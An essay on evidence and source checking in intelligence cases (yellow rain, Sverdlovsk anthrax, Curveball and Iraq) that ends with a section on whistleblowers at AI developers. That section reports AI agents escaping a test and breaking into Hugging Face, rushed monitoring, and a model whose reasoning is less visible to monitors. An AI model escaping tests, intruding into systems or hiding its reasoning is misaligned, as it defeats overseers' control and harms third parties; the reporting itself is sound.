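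Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories tested for them. An American naval researcher had found that trichothecenes disappeared from a leaf's surface in less than a week. But the yellow powder had already sat for seven months when the Minnesota laboratory reported its highest reading. Rapid decay could explain the negative results, but it would also make that positive result harder to believe.

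### Pollen and honeybees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put a sample of yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 samples of yellow spots and powder, and every one consisted mainly of pollen. American officials proposed that the Soviets had added the pollen so that the toxin would stay in victims' lungs, and Watson called the result a "very clever mixture".

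If the spots came from a weapon made in a Soviet factory, they should all have had much the same composition, and their pollen would probably have come from Soviet plants. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found pollen from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf. The pollen grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested their contents. Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognised the spots from their description as bee droppings.

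Entomologists did not yet know whether Asian honeybees defecated together in large numbers. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and the Thai bee expert Pongthep Akratanakul watched a swarm do so near Chiang Mai. Flying almost too high to see, the bees covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots in a few minutes. American officials confirmed the behaviour the next month, when a similar shower fell on their doctor and interpreter.

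Some villagers in China's Jiangsu province had already made the same mistake in 1976, when yellow drops fell across the province and they thought aircraft had sprayed poison. Chinese scientists found pollen in the drops and no unusual illness among the villagers, and concluded that the drops came from bees.

These findings established that the yellow spots were bee droppings. They did not rule out the use of a chemical weapon, because something other than the spots could have made people ill. But refugees had handed in the spots as samples of the poison, so anyone who still believed in a lethal spray had to explain why witnesses kept collecting bee droppings and never the spray itself.

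### Errors in the interviews

Until late 1983, most interviewers spoke only to refugees who said they had witnessed an attack. When an army medical team visited the camps in October 1979, its Hmong interpreters chose whom it met. Tucker adds that Hmong military leaders in the camps could also choose who spoke to investigators. People from the same villages who had noticed nothing unusual therefore had little chance to say so, which made the accounts look unanimous even if every speaker was honest.

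The army team's questionnaire assumed that the attacks had happened. Its first questions were about the person's health before "this incident" and where he had been when it happened. A better interviewer would first have asked what he remembered of that season, and let him bring up aircraft, sickness or yellow spots himself. The refugees usually knew what the visitors were investigating. Many hoped that cooperating would help them settle in a Western country, which gave them a reason to say what the Americans seemed to want to hear.

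A joint team from the Defense and State departments began more careful work in Thailand in November 1983. It re-interviewed earlier witnesses and looked for other people who had been in the same places. One man had said he saw chemical attacks on a village "with his own eyes" and watched six people die. When the team asked how he could have seen this while fighting in the distant jungle, he said others had told him about it. A woman whom a British nurse had recorded as a victim now denied ever experiencing a chemical attack. Another man described gassing while in a group but denied it when the interviewer took him outside alone.

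The team also spoke to a resistance leader who had lived since 1975 on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the alleged attacks in Laos took place. He had commanded about 40 men there and had never seen any sign of chemical weapons. He said that he reported what he saw, while other Hmong also reported what they had heard and felt to be true.

The earlier interviewers had recorded dates more exactly than the witnesses knew them. Many early records gave the exact day of an attack, and Haig's report stated that intelligence had confirmed military activity at the time and place of every lethal incident. When the team questioned three families whose houses had stood ten metres apart, the families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. The Hmong kept track of time mainly by seasons, so the earlier interviewers and interpreters had probably pressed people for a calendar date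 and written down whatever they offered.

Officials also overstated how closely the interviews agreed about symptoms. Haig's report described a typical combination of skin irritation, dizziness, nausea, and bloody vomiting and diarrhoea. Robinson and colleagues found that combination in only 5 of 217 interviews. An analyst who pooled symptoms from many people could describe an illness that hardly any of them had reported. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, one of those colleagues, counted bloody vomiting in 8 per cent of the interviews and rashes or blisters in 21 per cent.

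The re-interviews are an imperfect correction, because they took place years after many of the alleged events and a sceptical official can lead a witness too. But the team also investigated 36 fresh cases of suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984, and found medical confirmation of none. It attributed the symptoms of several patients to blast, smoke, heat or battle fatigue.

### The continuing defence and the Hmong objection

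Watson and two other analysts who had worked on the American assessment still stood by it in 2001. They thought it unlikely that people in places far apart would make up similar stories of attacks, and noted that witnesses had described dying animals and plants as well as sick people. Bees had defecated in Southeast Asia for centuries, yet the reports came from areas where communist armies were fighting rebels. Officials reported that lethal attacks fell sharply in 1983, and argued that American pressure had persuaded the Soviets to stop.

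Critics could explain why the reports came from areas under bombardment, because villagers there had good reason to fear anything that fell from the sky. The decline in reports fits either side's explanation, since reports would also fall once investigators began to question witnesses' accounts closely.

Meselson's critics had a better point about one of his own theories. He had suggested that villagers were eating mouldy grain in the season when bees produced their showers, and had connected the two. Kucewicz (1985) reported in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone*, that Meselson had sent food and faeces from Thailand to two laboratories and that every result was negative. Canadian scientists had found trichothecenes in the blood of 5 out of 270 Thais who had not reported attacks, and in 1987 British scientists reported them in Thai food crops. The toxins therefore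 occur naturally in the region, but nobody has shown that they made the Hmong ill.

The debate has continued in academic work. Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, systematically analysed a large body of declassified documents. They judged that the material strongly supported the claim that some chemical or biological weapon had been used, but did not allow a definitive conclusion. Tucker also considers the question open, and suggests that Vietnamese forces might have used an unknown incapacitating chemical, which would fit some of the symptoms. However, investigators never recovered a shell, bomb or fragment contaminated with a toxic agent. The American government said it had conclusive secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

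Many Hmong object that this argument has treated their dead as a side issue. In 2012 the American radio programme *Radiolab* interviewed Eng Yang, who had visited villages that reported attacks. His niece, the writer Kao Kalia Yang, translated. Robert Krulwich, a presenter, told her that her uncle had not seen a plane and that his account was hearsay. She answered that the Hmong had gathered honey for centuries and knew about bees, and that the world had taken no interest in their deaths. Krulwich then accused her of trying to "monopolize the story". He later apologised for this.

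People familiar with bees did not necessarily recognise the spots. Hmong refugees who were shown bee droppings on leaves identified them as the poison, and even Akratanakul had never noticed such deposits before the controversy. But the Yangs were right that the pollen evidence concerned only the spots. It gave no reason to doubt that villagers had died under attack, even if witnesses were mistaken about what killed them.

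### Two explanations for the deaths in Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, had 1.2 million people in 1979 and a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. Reports of an anthrax epidemic there reached the Western press early in 1980. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in the bacterium's spores. Soviet articles attributed the epidemic to meat from sick animals south of the city. American agencies believed that people had inhaled spores that escaped from the military facility.

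In 1988 Soviet doctors gave American specialists a detailed version of the meat explanation. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and said that 64 of the intestinal patients had died. Meselson, who had rejected the American charge in Laos, and several colleagues for a time found the Soviet account plausible, but they wanted more evidence. His team could not visit Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

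The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) used other sources in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They began with a government list of 68 dead, compiled to compensate the families, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives.

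The interviewers asked where each patient had worked and been before falling ill. Relatives could answer without any theory about the cause, and they were unlikely to forget a family member's workplace. Most patients had lived or worked in the south of the city. Nine had done neither, but five of those had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began at 8.30 am on Monday 2 April, and one family still had a diary recording the date. The reservists went home each evening, so if they were infected at the base, it happened during the day that week.

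The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. It mapped each of them to the place where they had probably spent their days that week, which was the workplace for most people and the home for pensioners, night workers and people on holiday. Of the 66, 57 fell inside a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more had worked outside the strip but lived in it, and the team moved them to their homes, which raised the total to 60. That adjustment slightly favoured the airborne explanation, but even without it 86 per cent of the mapped patients were in the strip.

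Livestock died of anthrax in six villages beyond the city, all on the same line. The furthest, Abramovo, was 50 kilometres from Compound 19. Seven sheep and a cow died or were slaughtered there, beginning with two sheep on 5 April. The team confirmed the losses with the owners of six of the sheep.

Finally, the team obtained wind records from the city's airport. Between the reservists' first class on 2 April and the first recorded human illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, when it came from the north-north-west between 4 a.m. and 7 p.m. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of readings showed a wind from that direction.

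### Which observations separated the explanations

Many facts about Sverdlovsk would not help an analyst choose between the competing explanations in Heuer's grid. Fever, vomiting, sudden death and sick animals south of the city would be expected with either route of infection. The most useful observations were those that were more likely under one explanation than the other.

| Observation | If tainted meat was the cause | If spores escaped into the air | What investigators found |
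|---|---|---|---|
| Location of patients | Wherever people bought or ate the meat | A narrow strip downwind of the source | 60 of 66 in one strip starting at Compound 19 |
| Reservists from other districts | No special risk, unless the base served the meat | At risk if they were at the base during the release | Five fell ill after attending from 2 April |
| Sick livestock | On the farms that supplied the meat, before people fell ill | Along the same line as the patients, at about the same time | Six villages on that line; first confirmed deaths on 5 April |
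| Wind | No connection with the cases | Along the strip shortly before the first illness | A match on 2 April |
| Bodies of the dead | Infection through the gut | Infection through the lungs | Signs of inhalation |

The last row came from Russian pathologists who carried out autopsies during the epidemic. Meselson (1993) reported their findings in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*. The findings provided a separate check because the evidence from victims' lungs did not depend on correct information about where they had worked.

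Bad meat could explain only some of these rows. A canteen at the base might have served it to the reservists, and a butcher might have sold it in the neighbourhood to the south. That would not explain why patients at the base, in the houses and at a ceramics factory were all along one line, or why the line continued through six villages in the direction of a rare wind. The alignment is also hard to attribute to chance, because by the study's figures the two compounds, the neighbourhood beside them and the factory had roughly 24,000 residents and workers, about 2 per cent of the city's population.

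The length of the outbreak seemed at first to favour contaminated meat as the cause. People kept falling ill for nearly six weeks, which would make sense if the meat was still on sale, whereas doctors had thought that inhaled anthrax caused illness within two to six days. But experiments on monkeys had shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks and that illness could begin as late as about 90 days after exposure, with longer delays after smaller doses. New cases also declined steadily from week to week, as expected after a single exposure.

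Documents also recorded that a sheep was slaughtered in one village on 28 March and that another died in Abramovo on 3 April, but Meselson and colleagues found no diagnosis of anthrax for either. Even a real case in March would not have overturned their conclusion, because anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917. The researchers could not explain why no patient was younger than 24. This is hard to explain by an airborne release, but at least as hard to explain by contaminated meat, since children eat meat too.

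The only comparable test for yellow rain was to examine the spots under a microscope, which could distinguish bee droppings from a manufactured agent because the two should contain different pollen. Testimony about illness could not show whether an attack had used a toxin. A villager who vomited after an air raid might have breathed in a toxin, tear gas or smoke, or might already have been ill, and would have described much the same symptoms in each case.

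Collecting more of these accounts helped less than it seemed to. Suppose that one account of poisoning is twice as likely if the attacks were real as if they were not. By Bayes' theorem, ten independent accounts would multiply the odds that the attacks were real by 1,024, but ten accounts that came from one rumour would only double them. Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two camps run by former officers of the CIA-backed army, where people shared news, leaders and often interpreters, so nobody knew how many of the reports were independent. In Sverdlovsk the relatives, the airport staff and the village vets had recorded or remembered different things, and none of them could have arranged for the results to fit together.

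Investigators could have looked for similar evidence in Laos by mapping where the sick and the healthy had been during a raid, comparing the map with flight paths and wind, searching the ground for bomb fragments, and taking blood within hours from victims and from neighbours who ate the same food. But the governments of Laos and Vietnam refused to let a United Nations team visit the sites, so it had to rely on interviews, and in 1982 it reported that it could neither prove nor dismiss the allegations. The Soviet government had also kept outsiders away from Sverdlovsk, but the dead there had fixed addresses, jobs and graves, so investigators could still reconstruct the pattern of deaths 13 years later. Hmong refugees had left their villages and could seldom give a reliable date for the alleged attacks.

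The map of Sverdlovsk showed where the spores came from, but not what the laboratory had been doing with them. Officials at the facility said they had been developing a vaccine. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, and did not claim to know what had caused the release. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the release to a clogged filter that someone had removed from an exhaust vent and not replaced, and describes Compound 19 as an anthrax production plant. Evidence of the wider purpose came from several senior defectors, whose accounts of a very large Soviet biological weapons programme supported one another.

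## Iraq's weapons and the source the analysts could not question

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, several Iraqis described mobile germ-weapon plants, and their accounts seemed to agree, as the Soviet defectors' accounts had. But nearly all the detail came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for senior policymakers. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and reported that it had mobile plants to make them. Most of the agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, mainly because it was trying to buy aluminium tubes. After the war the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, found no mobile plants, no biological stocks and no revived nuclear programme.

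Two American inquiries reconstructed what went wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005. Its *Case Study* is the report's chapter on Iraq.

### From Curveball to the estimate

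Curveball was Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He told the German foreign intelligence service that he had worked on a secret project to build seven mobile plants, that one had begun production in 1997, and that an accident in 1998 had killed 12 workers. American analysts found this easy to believe because Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors before, and because they already expected germ-weapon programmes everywhere to move from large fixed factories to small mobile ones. A State Department analyst later called this "a built-in bias".

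The Germans would not let American officers question Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to Americans. Instead, the Germans passed information from their interviews to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that dealt with human sources. Curveball spoke English and Arabic, the Germans translated his words into German, and American officers translated the German into English. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that this had caused some misunderstandings. The Germans also refused to hand over the transcripts, according to the National Security Archive, so nobody in Washington could check what the interviewers had asked or which words were Curveball's.

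Defense HUMINT distributed almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officials did not try to check the source, because they saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. But analysts could judge only whether the story was consistent and technically possible. They needed officers who could look into his past to find out whether he had held the job he described and what he hoped to gain.

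People still disagree about what Curveball claimed. In the *Los Angeles Times*, Drogin and Goetz reported that five senior German intelligence officials said they had warned the Americans that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. The American officer who had handled the reports wrote much the same to the Senate committee in December 2003, but withdrew it a month later, saying he had misread some of the reports in his haste. The reports that reached Washington did describe production. The German officials had an obvious reason to blame the Americans, but Curveball's account was translated twice and there were no transcripts, so his claims may well have become exaggerated before they reached Washington.

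The analysts then dropped most of their remaining caveats. In December 2000 they had written that a single credible source suggested Iraq was producing germ agents, and that they could not confirm it. In October 2002 they wrote that Iraq "has" biological weapons and cited multiple sources for the mobile plants. They called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his descriptions were technically plausible, but a policymaker would have assumed that somebody had checked him. The State Department analyst said that without Curveball they could honestly have claimed only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy suitable parts.

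### How one source came to look like several

The analysts did have other material that seemed to support Curveball, but each item established much less than he had claimed.

| Apparent support | What it contained | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum seeker, June 2001 | One report of transportable germ plants at an arms factory | Untested source, who retracted the claim in October 2003 |
| Defector from the Iraqi National Congress, March 2002 | One report that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories | Research rather than production, from a man the DIA declared a fabricator in May 2002 |
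| Another human source | One report of fermenters on trucks and railway cars | A single report, against about 100 from Curveball |
| Iraqi officials' notes, found in 1995 | Discussion of mobile fermentation | Evidence of an idea, not of a finished plant |
| Satellite images | Buildings at the places Curveball named | Evidence that he knew the places; no plants visible |
| A trial by American contractors | A copy of his design that reportedly worked | Evidence that such a plant was possible |

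Little information about the trial is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* credits Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist, with noticing a brief reference to the trial in the commission's report.

The October estimate should not have used the report from the Iraqi National Congress defector, whose exile group wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The DIA officer who questioned him thought he was embellishing and had been coached, but the DIA described him as reliable in its report. In May 2002 the agency issued a notice that he was a fabricator. However, it did not recall his report or attach the notice to the electronic file, so an analyst who opened the file had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious. By July analysts were using the report again. It contributed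 to the October estimate and to the speech that Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, gave to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech but did not realise that this man was the source being discussed.

The defector's story may have started with UN inspectors. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, told the *New Yorker* in 2004 that he had once shared his suspicion about mobile laboratories with Ahmed Chalabi, the exile group's leader. If Chalabi's people passed it on, the defector's testimony that reached Washington repeated an inspector's guess. The CIA found no evidence that the group had directed Curveball, so this could explain the defector's report but not Curveball's.

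Analysts also counted satellite images that matched Curveball's story as support and explained away those that did not. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noticed that a wall blocked the route he said the trailers took at Djerf al-Naddaf, a site central to his story. The analysts set this aside, speculating that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.

### Who doubted Curveball, and where the doubts stopped

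The only American official to meet Curveball before the war was a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA. He met him in May 2000 to check for signs of exposure to a germ agent or vaccination against one, but the results were inconclusive. He noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had told the Americans that Curveball spoke none. The specialist shared his concerns informally with CIA colleagues. On 4 February 2003, after reading a draft of Powell's speech, he emailed them to the deputy head of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons. The deputy replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or had not said.

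In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of Curveball's reporting but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans asked their representative over lunch for access to Curveball. According to the division head, the representative said that Curveball was "crazy" and perhaps a fabricator, and that the German service would deny this if asked officially. The division head passed the warning to three offices. He thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other good sources.

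On 19 December Margaret Henoch, a manager in the division, argued with a CIA weapons analyst about whether to rely on Curveball. Henoch said nobody had properly checked him. She was also suspicious because his reports had improved over time and then declined once he had secured the right to stay in Germany. The analyst answered that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting. He deferred to the analyst as the expert on the case and drafted a summary that began with the reasons to believe Curveball and mentioned only later that the Germans might be losing confidence in him.

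Henoch recalled that she then took her concerns to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, who told her such judgements belonged to analysts. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but said he would have agreed with that view. Defense HUMINT had also left analysts to check the source, while the analysts drew confidence from the Germans' official support for him, so each group could assume that another had done the checking.

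Accounts of what happened next conflict. The division head said he had warned McLaughlin in person. He also said he had told George Tenet, the CIA director, by telephone the night before the speech that the German reporting had problems. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning, and Tenet said he and the division head had not discussed Curveball. The WMD Commission concluded that some doubts reached McLaughlin, though perhaps in a weaker form, and found no evidence that they reached Powell. It noted that officials' criticism grew milder when they put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

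The CIA was also slow to admit its mistake. Its analysts in Iraq learned in autumn 2003 that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the project began. Travel records later confirmed that he was abroad during the supposed accident. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency recalled his reports in May. It suspected he had lied to win asylum, but in 2011 he told the *Guardian* he had wanted to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

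The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the prewar analysis. But the Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed out that, just after that finding, the commission described how two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" about Curveball. One of them had raised doubts while in Iraq after the invasion, so that case does not show that anyone silenced analysts before the war. It would still have discouraged others at the agency from questioning the next popular source.

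Britain relied on the German reports too. In July 2004 Lord Butler's official review found them seriously flawed and concluded that they no longer justified the claim that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological agent. The review also examined MI6's main sources. MI6 had withdrawn one source's reports, doubted important material that a second had passed on from someone else, and found that a third had sometimes repeated what he heard in his own circle. It still trusted two others, whose reports had been less alarming than the rest. A service anxious to find weapons is likely to give alarming reports more attention, which rewards sources who exaggerate.

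### The aluminium tubes

Everyone agreed that Iraq was trying to buy the tubes, but they disagreed about what the tubes were for. In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq wanted tens of thousands of them, 81 millimetres across and made of a high-strength alloy called 7075-T6. The agencies obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms needed for a bomb. In April the Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, judged that the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons, and it later identified Iraq's Nasser 81 artillery rocket as the probable use.

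| Evidence | Case for centrifuges | Case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough for rotors | Used in rockets by at least 14 countries, and by Iraq itself |
| Dimensions | Similar to some old centrifuge designs | Identical to the Nasser 81, including wall thickness |
| Precision | Tighter than rockets seemed to need | Looser than centrifuges usually need; inexperienced engineers often over-specify when copying a design |
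| Price | Up to $17.50 each, supposedly high | $19.27 from an American manufacturer, without the tight tolerances |
| Quantity | Enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges | Far more centrifuges than any country seeking a bomb had run |
| Secret purchasing | Concealment of a nuclear programme | Necessary anyway, since sanctions banned all military imports |

CIA contractors also spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute without breaking it. Further tests in January 2003 at first suggested that the tubes were too weak. The contractors then issued a correction, which the CIA took to show that the tubes could survive 90,000 revolutions a minute, but the Department of Energy did not accept it.

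These tests could show only whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge, and every agency already agreed that they could. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that they would work poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and its earlier prototype had been four to five times as effective. The tubes' exact match with the Nasser 81 rocket was much better evidence of their purpose. Iraq had declared in 1996 that it used the same alloy in that rocket.

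The CIA was more confident in its view because the National Ground Intelligence Center, the army's experts on conventional weapons, considered it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. In early September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said that they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

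The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and reports that it had sought uranium in Niger. The department's analyst later admitted that it "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the overall judgement.

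The Iraq Survey Group later found evidence that engineers had demanded such precision because their rockets were inaccurate and they feared a domineering superior who wanted quick results. They tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong. This did not explain everything, because shortly before the war Iraq had accepted cruder home-made tubes for the same rockets. But Heuer warned analysts against overlooking this kind of explanation, in which people act out of muddle and without a plan.

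Analysts made a similar mistake about chemical weapons. In spring 2002 satellites photographed cargo trucks and a tanker at an ammunition depot. Iraq had once used that type of tanker for chemical decontamination, so analysts inferred that Iraq was moving chemical shells and therefore must have made more. They raised the upper estimate of its stockpile from 100 to 500 tonnes, largely because of this activity. A State Department analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the tanker could equally have been a fire-safety vehicle, which ordinary ammunition also requires.

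### What UN inspectors found in 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned on 27 November 2002. Before they withdrew on 18 March 2003, the teams looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles made 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and they supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. They found no biological weapons plants. Hans Blix, who led them, said in June 2003 that they had found something relevant at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence services, and that none of it was a weapon of mass destruction.

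Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. They also examined documents that supposedly recorded Niger's sale of uranium to Iraq, and immediately recognised them as forgeries. Among other errors, one was dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that day was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome had received the documents in October 2002, but CIA analysts obtained copies only months later and did not examine them properly until about the time the IAEA did.

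American analysts had some reason to distrust negative findings. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a larger germ-weapon programme than they had suspected. Iraq had secretly destroyed its stocks in 1991, and only a few of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions, so few people could have told the inspectors that the weapons no longer existed.

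The analysts also treated failed searches as evidence of concealment. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that years of "fruitless searches" by earlier inspectors showed that the mobile plants were well hidden. No search could have disproved this view. A failed search should reduce confidence that a plant exists, and reduce it more if the search was likely to find one. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that a plant exists, and each search has a one-in-five chance of finding it if it does. One failed search should reduce her confidence to 88 per cent, ten to 49 per cent, and twenty to 9 per cent. This assumes that the searches are independent. If the operator received warnings and moved the plant, each failure would be less informative.

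Inspectors could learn more by testing a specific claim. They visited Djerf al-Naddaf in early February 2003, a few days after Powell's speech, and found no sign of germ-weapon work. Any trailers might have left by then, but the wall was still there, so they could never have used the route that Curveball described.

### Changes to source checking

By the time the commission reported in 2005, Defense HUMINT had begun reissuing fabricators' reports with a warning or recall notice attached, and the director of the CIA was working on a similar system for all the agencies. These measures directly addressed the failure over the Iraqi National Congress defector, but the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which briefings had used a discredited source.

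Rules issued in 2007 required analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. For each National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies that collected the information also had to submit formal assessments of their sources' credibility. These rules applied to the November 2007 estimate on Iran, in which the agencies reversed themselves and judged that Iran had stopped work on nuclear weapons in 2003. In 2015 the IAEA likewise concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons effort had taken place before the end of 2003. The reversal suggests that the agencies had become more willing to abandon an established view, though one estimate can't show that the new rules were responsible.

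The case of Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, suggests that the reforms did not solve the problem of relying on another service's source. Jordanian intelligence presented him to the CIA as an agent inside al-Qaeda, and no CIA officer had met him. A Jordanian officer warned a CIA counterpart that he might be working for al-Qaeda, but the warning did not reach the people planning to meet him. In December 2009, CIA staff let him into their base at Khost in Afghanistan without searching him, and he detonated a bomb that killed seven CIA officers and contractors.

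## Employees who report from inside AI developers

American officers could not question Curveball or test al-Balawi's loyalties before they relied on them. An employee of an AI developer is much easier to check, because a regulator or journalist can confirm where she works and what she works on. Getting her to report at all is harder. Most of the public cases so far come from OpenAI, so they may not be typical of the industry.

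### What employees can see

Anyone can test a released AI model, but only insiders can see how the company trained it, what staff do with unreleased versions, and which tests they shortened or skipped. In July 2024, for example, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. The company said it had not cut corners.

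In a more serious case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to a letter from 20 Democratic members of Congress, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers took this from the *New York Times*, and that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

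In late October OpenAI said that it had replayed the breach through new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That figure is probably too high, because engineers who build a monitor after an event know what to look for. The result still suggests that the two employees had identified an important gap at a time when no outsider could have known about it.

Employees also know about design choices. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step in a chain of thought, which staff can read for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies discussed efforts to build models that would reason for longer while writing less of it down. The public heard of this on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used such a technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused"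 but also worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. These details come from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

No employee sees all of a developer's work. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on one model had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. Someone who runs tests may not know what the training team has changed, much as Portnoy's machinist might not know what his missile part was for. This secrecy protects valuable work from spies and competitors, but it also reduces the number of people who could recognise a problem.

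Confidentiality agreements, which mainly protect trade secrets, limit what the remaining people can repeat. In AI, a trade secret can itself be the safety problem. An employee who worries about a design that hides a model's reasoning can't fully explain her worry without describing the design. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work in its offices, but it tells its staff not to share model architectures with them.

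### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Before the Vox report, outsiders could not tell whether former employees rarely criticised the company because they were content or because they had signed.

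In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal act. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism of risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information after other ways of raising concerns had failed. This was the hardest request for a company to accept, because the employee would decide whether those other ways had failed.

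The following month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

Another dispute from 2024 closely resembles the later dismissals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, said OpenAI dismissed him that April for showing three outside researchers a document on safety preparations, from which he had removed what he considered sensitive. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI regarded the sharing as a leak and said his concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

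Complaints continued after the exit agreements changed. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that employees who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what they could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) describes similar accusations from OpenAI's economics team. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025, and at least one colleague also left amid claims that the company was playing down AI's economic harms. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination.

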